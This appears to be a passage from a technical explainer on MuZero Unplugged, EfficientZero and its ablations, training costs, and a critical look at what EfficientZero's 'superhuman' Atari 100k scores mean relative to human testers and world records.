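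The data came from RL Unplugged, a public benchmark with 200 million frames of recorded DQN play for each of 46 Atari games. On this benchmark, 0% is random play and 100% is the score of the DQN agent that produced the recordings, so the percentages are not comparable with the human-normalised ones above. A network trained to imitate the recorded actions had a median score of 54%. MuZero Unplugged had a median of 265% and matched or beat DQN in 44 games. It scored slightly lower than DQN in Atlantis and well below it in Amidar, with 963 to DQN's 1,557.

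An agent can outperform its data because the recordings contain good and bad choices in similar situations, and a search with a learned model can tell them apart. Schrittwieser and colleagues measured the contribution of search by adding it in different places:

| Training target for the policy | Playing from the policy network | Playing with search |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions | 54% | 170% |
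| Search by Reanalyse | 203% | 265% |

Search during play tripled the score of a network that had only learned to imitate. Training on search results helped even more, and the resulting policy network did better without search than the imitating network did with it. This agrees with Hamrick and colleagues' finding that MuZero gains most from planning during learning.

MuZero Unplugged can still learn only about actions that its data covers. With simulated bodies that have many controls, it could miss even those, because its search considers only actions sampled from the policy. At first the policy almost never samples the recorded actions, so the search rarely evaluates them, even if they are good. On a task where a simulated human learns to run, MuZero Unplugged scored 3 out of 1,000, but it scored 633 when Schrittwieser and colleagues always included the recorded action among the candidates.

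MuZero Unplugged also performed poorly on small datasets. In Pong, it scored −16 with only 2 million frames and 16 with 20 million, while the offline method CQL scored 19 with 2 million. On an easy balancing task with just 40 recorded episodes, MuZero Unplugged overfitted and got worse as training went on.

Learning from fixed data shows clearly that sample efficiency and compute efficiency are separate, because every method has the same experience. *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) replaced MuZero Unplugged's tree search with a one-step lookahead. On the same Atari recordings, it outperformed MuZero Unplugged by 43% and reached an interquartile mean of 150% in one hour, compared with 17.8 hours for MuZero Unplugged on the same hardware. The paper argues that full tree search needs both an accurate model and many simulations, and that a shallow lookahead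 tolerates an inaccurate model better.

### When data is cheap

Schrittwieser and colleagues cite robotics, health care and education as fields where experience is costly or risky to collect but records are plentiful. Games are different, because a simulator can often produce new play faster than an agent can learn from it. *PufferLib 2.0* (2025) includes 12 simple environments that each run at more than a million steps per second on one processor core. PPO trains on them at 300,000 to 1.2 million steps per second with one consumer graphics card. Atari is slower, at up to 30,000 steps per second, but at that speed the Atari 100k allowance would be used up in just over three seconds.

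Under these conditions a replay buffer saves very little. Searching an old position again may take longer than playing several new ones, and new play has no stale targets. PPO avoids most problems with reuse by making only a few passes over each batch of play before discarding it.

Cornelisse (2026), in *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, took this approach with the full version of Craftax, which adds dungeon levels and magic to the survival game. Cornelisse trained a network of 14 million parameters from scratch with PPO for 20 billion steps. The agent learned to make armour and cast fireballs, reached the sixth dungeon level, and earned 71% of the maximum reward. At Atari's rate of 15 decisions a second, 20 billion steps would take 42 years. Cornelisse was not aiming for sample efficiency, and by that measure the result is very poor.

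Even when data is easy to generate, training on more of it has limits. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) trained a PPO agent on the easier Craftax-Classic for 100 billion steps, and the agent's improvement began to slow at around 10 billion. The agent saved at that point could do almost everything in the game, but it collected a diamond, one of the two hardest achievements, in only 35% of its episodes.

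## EfficientZero: three changes to MuZero

On the 26 games of Atari 100k, Ye and colleagues' implementation of MuZero with Reanalyse had a median human-normalised score of 0.227 and a mean of 0.562. SPR, which does no search, had already reached 0.415 and 0.704. The benchmark should suit MuZero with Reanalyse, because it limits real play but not computation.

Ye and colleagues give three reasons why MuZero performs poorly with little data. First, its model learns only from rewards, values and policies, which then contain too little information. Most rewards are zero, the value targets include the network's own early guesses, and the policy targets come from a search that uses the same poor model. Second, rewards are hard to predict even with plenty of data, because the exact step at which a reward will arrive is often unclear, and the errors add up as the search goes deeper. Third, the value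 targets include rewards earned by older and weaker versions of the agent, which is the off-policy problem.

EfficientZero makes one change to MuZero for each cause and reaches a median of 1.090 and a mean of 1.943, according to the revised paper. In the original conference version, Ye and colleagues reported a median of 1.160 and a mean of 1.904.

### Matching predicted states to real screens

MuZero's training never compares the hidden state that the dynamics function $g$ predicts with the one that the representation function $h$ computes from the next real screen. De Vries and colleagues found that the two ended up in different regions of the hidden-state space. EfficientZero adds a consistency loss that pulls the prediction towards the encoding of the real screen. This needs no extra play because the next screen is already in the replay buffer.

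Suppose the agent moved its paddle left at time $t$. The representation function encodes the screens at $t$ and $t+1$ as $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$, and the dynamics function predicts $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ from $s_t$ and "left". A small network $P_1$, the projector, turns both $s_{t+1}$ and $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ into lists of 1,024 numbers. Another small network $P_2$, the predictor, then processes only the list that came from $\hat{s}_{t+1}$. The loss compares the two results:

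$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{consistency}} = -\frac{p \cdot z}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert z\rVert}, \qquad p = P_2(P_1(\hat{s}_{t+1})), \qquad z = \text{sg}\big(P_1(s_{t+1})\big)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when one is a positive multiple of the other and 0 when they are unrelated, so the loss is lowest at −1. The operation sg, short for stop-gradient, makes training treat $z$ as a constant, so an error changes the prediction but not the target. Ye and colleagues compute this loss at each of the five unrolled steps and give it a weight of 2, compared with 1 for the policy error and 0.25 for the value error.

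The consistency loss gives the agent much more information to learn from at each step. In a step where nobody scores, MuZero learns from a reward of 0, one noisy value and at most 18 action probabilities. The consistency loss adds a target of 1,024 numbers from the first minute of play, before the agent has found any reward.

In the courtyard game with the key and the door, a model trained with this loss could learn from the first pick-up that the key disappears from the ground, provided that $h$ encodes the key. The same loss would also train the model to predict the clouds if $h$ encoded those. Because the loss does not favour details that affect the score, the model is less free than MuZero's to ignore details that don't. The task is still less demanding than SimPLe's prediction of every pixel, because the target is the network's own summary of the screen.

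### Why the hidden states do not collapse

A loss of this kind would reach its minimum if $h$ encoded every screen as the same list of numbers, because $g$ could then always predict the next one. Researchers call this useless solution representational collapse. EfficientZero's other losses discourage it, since a constant hidden state cannot distinguish a good position from a bad one, but they provide little information early in training, when the agent needs the consistency loss most.

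Ye and colleagues took their safeguard from SimSiam, a method for learning from unlabelled images. In *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, Chen and He (2020) made two altered copies of an image and trained a network to produce similar outputs for both, with a predictor on one side and a stop-gradient on the other. When they removed only the stop-gradient, the loss fell to its minimum almost at once and the outputs became identical. A classifier using those outputs recognised 0.1% of test images, which is chance level with 1,000 categories, compared with 67.7% with the stop-gradient. Removing the predictor had the same result.

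The predictor also has to be on only one side. *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022) reports that a version with the predictor on both sides collapsed, reaching 1% accuracy compared with 66.62% for the one-sided version. EfficientZero keeps this asymmetry by passing the real screen's encoding through the projector but not the predictor.

A toy game shows why the stop-gradient matters. The game alternates between screen A and screen B, and the hidden state is a single number, currently 1 for A and −0.5 for B. The dynamics function multiplies this number by a constant, and the constant with the smallest squared error is −0.8. The function then predicts −0.8 for B and 0.4 for A, which are too low by 0.3 and 0.6.

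With the stop-gradient, each error changes only the number that the prediction started from. A small update lowers A's number in proportion to 0.24 and B's in proportion to 0.48. The sum of the two squares does not change, since

$$1 \times (-0.24) + (-0.5) \times (-0.48) = 0$$

As training continues, the numbers approach 0.79 and −0.79. Multiplying either number by −1 then predicts the other perfectly, and the two screens are still distinct. Without the stop-gradient, each error would also pull the real encoding down towards the low prediction, by a further 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B. The same sum would then be −0.45, so the hidden states would shrink with every update.

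Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, proved the general version. Let $\Phi$ be a table with one row for each state of the game and one column for each number in the hidden state. If the predictor is always the best one for the current table, and the updates are very small and use a stop-gradient, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\Phi^\top \Phi = 0$$

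The best predictor leaves only errors that are uncorrelated with the hidden state, and updates based on such errors rotate the columns without shrinking them. The columns therefore keep their lengths and the angles between them, so columns that start out different cannot become the same. Tang and colleagues also simulated 100 small random games and found that the columns began to merge when they removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the predictor.

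The proof covers linear networks and a fixed policy, whereas EfficientZero's networks are nonlinear and its policy changes during training. Tang and colleagues suggest that real systems come close to meeting the proof's condition on the predictor, because the predictor is usually a small network that can learn faster than the large network it comes after. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) proves a similar result for linear models and extends it to targets from a slowly changing copy of the network, as in SPR.

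### Evidence for the consistency loss

To see what the consistency loss changed, Ye and colleagues trained EfficientZero with and without it, froze both networks, and used a decoder to turn hidden states back into pictures. Both versions gave good pictures of the current screen, but only the version trained with the loss gave recognisable pictures of the next five screens, which the dynamics function had to predict. The other version's predicted states may still have contained the information, because a decoder can miss what a network represents, as Guei and colleagues saw with the ball in Breakout.

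The benefit of the consistency loss varies between environments. *LightZero* (Niu, Pu and colleagues, 2023) tested it independently by reimplementing nine algorithms of the AlphaZero and MuZero family in a common framework. Adding the loss to MuZero improved its results in five of six Atari games and made no difference in Ms. Pac-Man. In Lunar Lander, where the agent receives a short list of numbers instead of an image, the advantage was small. In noughts and crosses the loss stayed high, so the predicted states never matched the encoded ones. Poorly chosen settings could also prevent the agent from learning at all. These results may explain why de Vries and colleagues, who worked with short lists of numbers, had found only mixed benefits.

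EfficientZero trains on slightly altered copies of the game screens, shifted by up to four pixels and changed in brightness. This data augmentation had been responsible for much of the earlier progress on Atari 100k, so it might have explained EfficientZero's gain. Ye and colleagues tested this on eight games. Without augmentation, the agent scored higher in Asterix and Up N Down and lower in the other six, mostly by a small margin. Without the consistency loss, it scored lower than both other versions in all eight. In Q*bert, for example, the full agent scored 15,269, the one without augmentation 14,286, and the one without the consistency loss 2,305.

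### Predicting the sum of the rewards

In Pong, a player who doesn't move will clearly miss an approaching ball, but it is hard to say at exactly which of the next steps the point will be lost. MuZero has to predict the reward of each step separately, so it has to guess the moment. Ye and colleagues point out that people do not try to do this, and that the search doesn't need it either. The search uses predicted rewards only as part of a sum:

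$$Q(s_t, a) = \underbrace{\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \gamma^i r_{t+i}}_{\text{value prefix}} + \gamma^k v_{t+k}$$

They call the sum the value prefix, and EfficientZero predicts it directly from the sequence of hidden states:

$$\text{value prefix} = f(s_t, \hat{s}_{t+1}, \dots, \hat{s}_{t+k-1})$$

Suppose that the ball is equally likely to pass the paddle at step 2, 3 or 4, and that it happens to pass at step 3. Leaving out the discount, the actual values and the best possible predictions are:

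| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual reward | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Best prediction of the reward | 0 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Actual sum so far | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Best prediction of the sum | 0 | −0.33 | −0.67 | −1 | −1 |

The predicted sum is exactly right from step 4 onwards, no matter when the ball passes. The predicted individual rewards are wrong at all three uncertain steps.

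The best predictions of the single rewards also add up to −1, so a perfectly trained MuZero would lose nothing by adding them, but imperfect training introduces errors. MuZero predicts each reward from one hidden state. If the hidden state for step 4 is too inaccurate to show whether the ball has already passed, the network may count the lost point twice or miss it. Ye and colleagues call this the state aliasing problem. EfficientZero's function $f$ is an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence and carries a memory from one item to the next, so it can keep track of whether it has counted the point. It also has a training target at every unrolled step, since the buffer contains all the rewards. The LSTM trains on sequences of five steps, and in deeper searches the program clears its memory after every five.

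Ye and colleagues tested this on a fixed set of 100,000 Pong steps from a half-trained agent, keeping part of the data for validation. They trained one network to predict single rewards and another to predict the value prefix. The first network had a lower training error, but after five unrolled steps the second had a much smaller validation error. This suggests that the first network had memorised when points were lost instead of learning to predict it. They ran the test only on Pong, the game that had given them the idea.

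The results across games are less clear. Ye and colleagues' scores do not fit their claim that the value prefix matters more in games with rare rewards, such as Pong, than in games with frequent rewards, such as Q*bert. Without the value prefix, the Pong score fell only from 20.1 to 16.8, while the Q*bert score fell by more than half, from 13,782 to 6,360. Niu and colleagues compared EfficientZero with a MuZero that had only the consistency loss. EfficientZero did better in Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout, about the same in four other Atari games, and much worse in a task with very rare rewards. They conclude that the choice between the two should depend on the task.

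### Shorter targets for older play

Reanalyse leaves old rewards in the value target, and Schrittwieser and colleagues had found that removing them completely lowered the score. EfficientZero removes some of them, depending on the age of the data:

$$z_t = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \gamma^i u_{t+i} + \gamma^l\, \nu^{\text{MCTS}}_{t+l}$$

Here each $u$ is a recorded reward, and $\nu^{\text{MCTS}}_{t+l}$ is the average value found by a new search, with the newest available network, from the stored screen $l$ steps later. The horizon $l$ is

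$$l = 5 - \left\lfloor \frac{T_{\text{now}} - T_{\text{played}}}{0.3 \times 100{,}000} \right\rfloor, \quad \text{but at least } 1$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The horizon therefore loses one reward for every 30,000 training steps since the agent played the move. Take a move from step 20,000 that the agent trains on at step 90,000. It is 70,000 steps old, 70,000 divided by 30,000 is 2.33, and rounding down gives 2, so the target uses three recorded rewards instead of five.

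| Age of the move, in training steps | Recorded rewards in the target |
|---|---|
| Under 30,000 | 5 |
| 30,000 to 59,999 | 4 |
| 60,000 to 89,999 | 3 |
| 90,000 to 119,999 | 2 |

Training lasts 120,000 steps, so the lower limit of one reward hardly ever applies.

Suppose the old move was in a Pong rally that the agent lost on the fifth step, with recorded rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0 and −1. EfficientZero's discount is $0.997^4$, or about 0.988 per step. If the value after the lost point is 0.2, the five-step target is $-0.953 + 0.942 \times 0.2$, or about −0.76. The three-step target stops two steps before the miss. If the paddle can still reach the ball from there and a new search gives that position a value of 0.5, the target is $0.965 \times 0.5$, or about 0.48, and the old mistake no longer affects it.

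To measure the effect, Ye and colleagues trained an agent on Up N Down and saved its play from different stages of training. They estimated the true values by playing on with the final agent and compared them with the targets. The correction reduced the average error from 0.657 to 0.569 for play from step 20,000, and from 0.441 to 0.397 for play from step 100,000. Older play had worse targets, and the correction cut the error by between a tenth and a fifth at every stage. Up N Down is a favourable example, since the agent's score there fell from 17,264 to 4,897 without the correction. Removing it hardly changed the scores in Pong and Q*bert.

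They also tested the correction's two parts separately on eight games. Using the full five rewards regardless of age lowered the agent's scores a lot in several games, including Q*bert, where the score fell from 15,269 to 7,945. Replacing the fresh search value with the network's own estimate had a much smaller effect, with a Q*bert score of 14,738. The shorter horizon therefore matters more, and a model-free agent could use it just as well. The fresh search adds little to the scores, although it doubles the amount of searching in Reanalyse.

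### What each change contributes

Ye and colleagues then removed one change at a time and retrained the agent on all 26 games. The last column of the table counts the games in which the complete agent outscored the version in that row.

| Version | Median | Mean | Games won by the complete agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete EfficientZero | 1.090 | 1.943 | |
| Without the off-policy correction | 0.836 | 1.475 | 20 |
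| Without the value prefix | 0.552 | 1.482 | 20 |
| Without the consistency loss | 0.340 | 0.881 | 21 |
| MuZero | 0.227 | 0.562 | 24 |

The consistency loss is the most important of the three. Without it, the agent's median score is lower than SPR's, even with the search, the value prefix and the corrected targets. Niu and colleagues also found that MuZero with only the consistency loss added did about as well as EfficientZero in most of their Atari games.

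The value prefix and the correction are harder to rank. The value prefix looks much more important by the median, but the two are equal by the mean. With 26 games, the median is the average of the 13th and 14th best scores, which for the complete agent are Pong at 1.16 and Q*bert at 1.02. When Ye and colleagues removed the value prefix, Asterix, Q*bert, Road Runner and Up N Down all fell from above human level to below it. These four drops lowered the 13th and 14th best scores to 0.64 and 0.47, which halved the median.

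The contributions of the three changes are also not additive. Removing each change separately lowers the median by 0.750, 0.538 and 0.254, a total of 1.542, but the whole gain over MuZero is only 0.863. The changes must therefore help more in combination, so the improvement cannot be divided into fixed shares. Ye and colleagues did not add the changes to MuZero one at a time, which would have shown how much each helps alone.

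Random variation makes the scores for single games unreliable. EfficientZero's three main runs on Asterix scored 18,422, 43,220 and 15,031. In smaller tests on eight games with shorter training, the complete agent scored 6,219 on Asterix and a version without data augmentation scored 13,884. The ranking of the consistency loss is still reliable because its effect is large and appears in most games, but a difference of a few per cent in one game means very little.

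Ye and colleagues found that when data is plentiful, the consistency loss still speeds up training, the value prefix helps mainly early on, and the off-policy correction becomes unnecessary.

The changes also helped outside Atari. Ye and colleagues ran EfficientZero ten times on three simulated control tasks, with images as input and 100,000 steps of experience. The controls are continuous, so they divided each one into five settings.

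| Task | MuZero | EfficientZero | SAC with exact positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 219 | 813 | 835 |
| Reaching a target with an arm | 493 | 952 | 746 |
| Catching a ball in a cup | 542 | 942 | 746 |

SAC in the last column received exact measurements of the simulated body instead of images, which normally makes a task much easier. EfficientZero nearly matched it on one task and beat it on the other two. Ye and colleagues chose these three tasks because they have few controls, and the number of possible actions grows exponentially with the number of controls.

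### Smaller changes to the search and the network

EfficientZero's search differs from MuZero's in two details. One is the starting value of untried actions. MuZero sets it to 0, which after rescaling is the value of the worst action in the tree. EfficientZero averages the values of the actions already tried from the same position with an estimate carried down from the previous position. If the tried actions are worth 0.5 and 0.7 and the carried-down estimate is 0.6, an untried action starts at 0.6. Ye and colleagues report that this improved exploration but give no scores for it.

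MuZero's rescaling of values in the search tree can also magnify noise, especially with little data. If all the values lie between 0 and 0.0001, two actions worth 0.00001 and 0.00005 become 0.1 and 0.5, and the search strongly prefers the second even though they differ by only 0.00004. EfficientZero divides by at least 0.01, so the two actions become 0.001 and 0.005, and the choice between them depends mainly on the priors and visit counts.

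The network is much smaller than the original MuZero's. The dynamics function has one residual block instead of 16, the hidden state has 2,304 numbers instead of 9,216, and the input is the last four screens instead of the last 32. Ye and colleagues found that the small network did not limit performance with so little data. Each search uses 50 simulations. The program also limits the size of individual rewards to keep values in the search on a similar scale. It discounts later rewards more steeply than the original MuZero, so a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.30 of an immediate one instead of 0.74. The MuZero baseline used the same settings as EfficientZero, so its low score does not show how the original settings would have performed.

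### Three hundred uses of every step

EfficientZero makes 120,000 updates with 256 samples each, or 30.7 million draws from a buffer of 100,000 steps. It draws each step 307 times on average, compared with about eight for DQN. Each sample also includes the five steps that follow it.

The agent plays one step per update for the first 100,000 updates, then trains for 20,000 more without playing. If it starts training after 2,000 steps and draws at random from everything played so far, by update 100,000 it has drawn step 1,000 about 1,000 times and step 99,000 fewer than three times. During the last 20,000 updates, it draws each step about 51 more times. Ye and colleagues included these updates so that the agent could make full use of its latest play, and they cut the learning rate to a tenth at update 100,000.

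In practice the program draws steps with larger value errors more often, so the actual counts differ somewhat. Ye and colleagues found that this prioritisation made little difference with so little data.

EfficientZero reuses its data far more than SPR does, but without the resets that Nikishin and colleagues needed. Part of the reason may be that Reanalyse changes the targets between draws. The agent sees the same screen 300 times, but its policy and value targets for that screen keep improving, so memorising the earliest ones does not reduce the loss for long. Ye and colleagues did not test this explanation.

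### Training time

Ye and colleagues needed seven hours on four graphics processors (GPUs) to train an agent on one game, or 28 GPU-hours for 111 minutes of play. Most of that computation goes to searching old positions again. Each training sample needs six searches by Reanalyse for the policy targets and six more for the value targets. With 50 simulations per search, that is 600 calls to the model per sample, or about 18 billion over the whole run. Choosing actions during play takes only about five million calls.

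Ye and colleagues reduced training time by searching many trees at once and writing the tree operations in C++. These operations run on the CPU while the network runs on the GPUs, so training speed depends on both. *EfficientZero Remastered*, an independent attempt to train the agent, needed one to two days on a single high-end GPU with 32 CPU cores. Its developers suspect that the cores were too slow. They also saw progress stall between 75,000 and 100,000 steps in some runs, but had too few runs to tell why.

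*SpeedyZero* (Mei, Gao and colleagues, 2023) shortened training by dividing it among several machines and reducing the data sent between them. One machine plays, another searches old positions, and a third updates the network. Mei, Gao and colleagues report a speed-up of up to 14.5 times over EfficientZero with similar sample efficiency.

Spreading the work this widely requires larger batches, which can make training unstable. Mei and colleagues added two techniques to prevent this. Clipped LARS is an optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes) designed for large batches. Priority Refresh is a new way of choosing which stored steps to train on, and it made the predicted values more stable and results more consistent between runs. The choice of steps therefore seems to matter more at this scale than it did in EfficientZero, where prioritising helped only a little.

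According to its abstract, *SpeedyZero* reached human-level performance on Atari in 35 minutes with 300,000 samples. If a sample is an environment step, this is three times the Atari 100k allowance and five and a half hours of play at normal speed. Training would then take about a tenth of the time a person would need to play that much.

Other work reduces the amount of search. *ReZero* (2024) periodically searches the whole buffer again instead of searching separately for every batch. On most of the games tested, it took a quarter to half of MuZero's training time per 100,000 steps and scored the same or better.

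## What "superhuman after two hours" means

Ye and colleagues write in their abstract that EfficientZero is the first algorithm to achieve "super-human performance on Atari games with such little data." This is true in the sense they define, because after 100,000 environment steps per game, the agent's mean and median human-normalised scores over 26 games are both above 1. However, the scores for single games show that it does not play most of them better than skilled players do. Whether it learns faster than people depends on what counts as experience.

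### Scores by game

The table lists the revised paper's scores, from highest normalised score to lowest. The human column gives the professional tester's scores, which Mnih and colleagues published with DQN.

| Game | Human tester | EfficientZero | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 30.5 | 414.1 | 1,432% |
| Demon Attack | 1,971 | 13,004 | 707% |
| Boxing | 12.1 | 52.7 | 438% |
| Krull | 2,666 | 5,663 | 381% |
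| Asterix | 8,503 | 25,558 | 306% |
| Crazy Climber | 35,829 | 83,940 | 292% |
| Road Runner | 7,845 | 17,751 | 226% |
| Assault | 742 | 1,263 | 200% |
| James Bond | 303 | 517 | 178% |
| Up N Down | 11,693 | 17,264 | 150% |
| Gopher | 2,413 | 3,260 | 139% |
| Kung Fu Master | 22,736 | 30,945 | 137% |
| Pong | 14.6 | 20.1 | 116% |
| Q*bert | 13,455 | 13,782 | 102% |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 21.8 | 74% |
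| Bank Heist | 753 | 351 | 46% |
| Battle Zone | 37,188 | 13,871 | 33% |
| Hero | 30,826 | 9,316 | 28% |
| Kangaroo | 3,035 | 724 | 23% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,952 | 1,281 | 15% |
| Alien | 7,128 | 809 | 8% |
| Amidar | 1,720 | 149 | 8% |
| Frostbite | 4,335 | 296 | 5% |
| Chopper Command | 7,388 | 1,117 | 5% |
| Seaquest | 42,055 | 1,100 | 2% |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 97 | 0.1% |

EfficientZero outscored the tester in 14 games and fell short in 12. Of those 12, only Freeway is between 50% and 100% of the tester's level, and six are under 10%.

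The 26 normalised scores add up to 50.5, which gives the mean of 1.943. Breakout contributes 14.3, or 28% of the total, and Breakout, Demon Attack and Boxing together contribute half. Breakout's normalised score is so high because the tester averaged only 28.8 points more than random play, so every further 29 points adds about 1 to the normalised score. The mean of the other 25 games is 1.45.

The median rests on just two games, Pong and Q*bert:

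$$\frac{1.156 + 1.025}{2} = 1.090$$

The median would stay the same even if the agent scored zero in all 12 games below the middle two. But the highest of those 12 scores is only 0.737, in Freeway, and if the agent had done only that well in Q*bert, the median would be 0.95.

Ye and colleagues also published the scores of each training run, three per game, so readers can calculate the measures that Agarwal and colleagues recommend. The interquartile mean of the 78 runs is about 1.02, almost exactly the tester's level. The optimality gap, which counts every score above the tester's as 1, is about 0.37.

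### Two versions of the result

The conference version's mean of 190.4% and median of 116.0% still appear alongside the revised 194.3% and 109.0%, partly because the revised paper repeats the old figures in its discussion of the results.

The method did not change between the versions, and a few games account for nearly all of the difference. The median fell because Pong went from 20.6 to 20.1 and Q*bert from 15,458 to 13,782. The mean rose by almost exactly the amount that Asterix added when its score went from 16,844 to 25,558. One Asterix run that scored 43,220 explains that jump, since the other two averaged 16,727, close to the original score. The revised paper also has a small inconsistency, because the three Q*bert runs it lists average 14,449, not 13,782. The higher figure would make the median 111.5%.

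Averaging over all 26 games separately for each run shows how much the headline depends on luck:

| Run | Mean | Median | Games above the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 192% | 116% | 14 |
| Second | 199% | 91% | 13 |
| Third | 192% | 109% | 13 |

In the second run, the Up N Down score was 8,096, below the tester's, so Freeway moved up into the middle pair and lowered the median to below 100%. Runs of different games are independent, so this way of grouping them is arbitrary and any other would be equally legitimate. The mean is steadier only because the Breakout score was high every time.

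Three runs per game was normal on this benchmark. Agarwal and colleagues tested how reliable such results are by comparing SPR, the model-free agent that held the previous record, with an artificially improved copy of itself. Detecting a 25% improvement in the median took 25 runs, and a 10% improvement took 100. With no improvement, two sets of 100 runs could still differ by 20%. The median of a few runs is also biased, so on average it is off in one direction. With five runs, the bias for SPR was more than a third of its lead over DrQ.

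Ye and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals, and EfficientZero is clearly ahead of every earlier agent on all four summary measures. Agarwal and colleagues found that the usual method makes these intervals too narrow with three runs. This hardly affects the comparison with SPR, since EfficientZero's median is 2.6 times as high, but it matters a lot for the comparison with the tester. Chance could easily produce a median 9% above human level, so the evidence supports "about as good as the tester on the median game" better than "superhuman".

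### The choice of games

Besides Montezuma's Revenge, the list of 26 games leaves out Pitfall and Venture, where MuZero also scored next to nothing.

If EfficientZero had also played these three games and done no better than random play, its mean over 29 games would be 1.74, still far above the tester's, and its median would be the 15th best score, Freeway's 0.74. The full set of Atari games also includes easy ones outside the 26, such as Atlantis, where strong agents can play on without dying. A fuller list could therefore have raised or lowered the average, so the Atari 100k figures are best read as results for those 26 games, not for Atari as a whole.

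The benchmark keeps two games where rewards are hard to find, and EfficientZero did badly in both. In Private Eye, it scored 100, 90 and 100 points. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, it scored 21.8 in all three runs. MuZero and every version of EfficientZero with one of its changes to MuZero removed also scored 21.8. The agents had probably all learned the same simple strategy, such as walking straight ahead regardless of traffic, and two hours of play were not enough to find a better one.

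Ye and colleagues trained a new network for each game, whereas the human tester learned all of them. "Superhuman on Atari" therefore does not describe a single network that can play every game. The Breakout network, for example, cannot play Pong, although both games are about hitting a ball with a paddle.

### Repeatable games

Ye and colleagues do not list sticky actions, Machado and colleagues' safeguard against memorised play, among their settings. They also end training episodes whenever the agent loses a life, which Machado and colleagues advise against because it uses game-specific knowledge to teach the agent to avoid dying. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde tested how much such rules matter in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019). They retrained the older agent Rainbow with sticky actions (a 25% chance of repeating the previous action), no information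 about lives, and all 18 joystick actions available in every game. Its median score fell by 38%, nearly as much as the difference between Rainbow and DQN. They ran most games only once and changed all three rules together, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from sticky actions.

MuZero seems less sensitive to sticky actions. When Schrittwieser and colleagues reran MuZero Reanalyse with them, its median score was only about 5% lower. But it learned from 200 million frames, while EfficientZero has 400,000. Sticky actions make the game random from the agent's point of view, so a model that predicts a single next state could be considerably harder to learn from two hours of play. Ye and colleagues' experiments do not test this.

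### Who the human was

The human benchmark is one professional games tester employed by DeepMind. According to the DQN paper, as quoted on AI Impacts' page *Atari early*, the tester played in the same simulator as the agents, with the sound off, and could not pause, save or reload. Ye and colleagues point out that the tester practiced each game for two hours, about as long as the agent did.

The tester's episodes lasted at most five minutes, though, while EfficientZero's could last 30 minutes, or 108,000 frames. In a game where a good player rarely dies, the score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed, so a limit six times as long can mean a score six times as high. For most games the effect is probably much smaller. When Toromanoff and colleagues raised Rainbow's limit from five minutes to 30, its median score rose by about 10% and its mean by 15%.

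The simulator also moves to the next frame only when the program sends an action, so the game stands still while EfficientZero runs its 50 simulations. The human tester had to react to a game running at 60 frames a second, without pausing. This difference may matter little for judging how much an agent learns from its experience, but the pauses help the agent in fast games such as Breakout and Boxing, where reaction time limits a person's score.

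### How good the tester was

"Superhuman" normally means better than the best people, as when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Here it means better than the tester, a competent player with two hours of practice. Toromanoff and colleagues compared the tester's scores in 58 games with the world records on Twin Galaxies, a website that collects video game records. On the scale where the tester is 100%, the median record is about 4,400%.

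Toromanoff and colleagues propose a different scale, on which random play is 0% and the world record is 100%. The table applies it to seven of the 26 games, using EfficientZero's revised scores and their figures for random play.

| Game | World record | Tester, % of record | EfficientZero, % of record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 85% | 98% |
| Freeway | 38 | 78% | 57% |
| Private Eye | 101,800 | 68% | 0.1% |
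| Breakout | 864 | 3.4% | 48% |
| Asterix | 1,000,000 | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Q*bert | 2,400,000 | 0.55% | 0.57% |
| Road Runner | 2,038,100 | 0.4% | 0.9% |

The tester's level varies enormously from game to game. The tester got more than two thirds of the way to the record in Private Eye but only 0.4% of the way in Road Runner, where an agent that has learned the basics can beat the tester. A human-normalised score of 200% can therefore be an excellent result in one game and a beginner's result in another.

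EfficientZero does not beat the record in any of the 26 games, and its median on this scale is about 0.9%. It comes closest in Pong, where the maximum score is 21 and one of its three runs averaged exactly 21.

Records are a very demanding standard because they are the best results ever achieved. Some were set in sessions of several hours, while the agent's scores are averages over episodes of no more than 30 minutes. Nobody sets a record after two hours of practice. Toromanoff and colleagues are right to object to the word "superhuman", but for measuring how much a player learns in two hours, a person with two hours of practice is a much better comparison than a record holder.

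### How fast people learn

One tester is a small sample, and the tester's scores show only the level reached after two hours. In *Human Learning in Atari*, Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) recorded how people play before that point. They recruited 127 people online and assigned each person one of four games they had not played before: Frostbite, Venture, Amidar or Star Gunner. The participants knew only that they could use the arrow keys and the space bar. They had to play for at least 15 minutes and earned a bonus for higher scores.

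Within a minute, people scored better than random play. Within a few minutes, they had passed the scores that a strong descendant of DQN reached after 115 hours. Within 15 minutes, they had reached the tester's level in three of the four games and had made substantial progress towards it in Amidar. The comparison with the tester favours the participants somewhat, because the learning curves use each person's best score so far, while the tester's score is an average. Even so, ordinary players seem able to approach the tester's two-hour level in much less time.

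Two of these games are in Atari 100k. EfficientZero reached 8% of the tester's level in Amidar and 5% in Frostbite, where the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo. Participants who had never seen Frostbite averaged 356 points in their first episode, while EfficientZero averaged 296 after two hours of play.

Frostbite has long been a standard example of this gap. *OCAtari* (2023) notes that Lake and colleagues proposed it as a challenge in 2017 because agents were poor at setting themselves multi-step goals, such as collecting certain objects while avoiding others. SPR scored 1,822 after two hours, so it is possible to learn more in that time, but searching with a learned model did not help EfficientZero on Frostbite.

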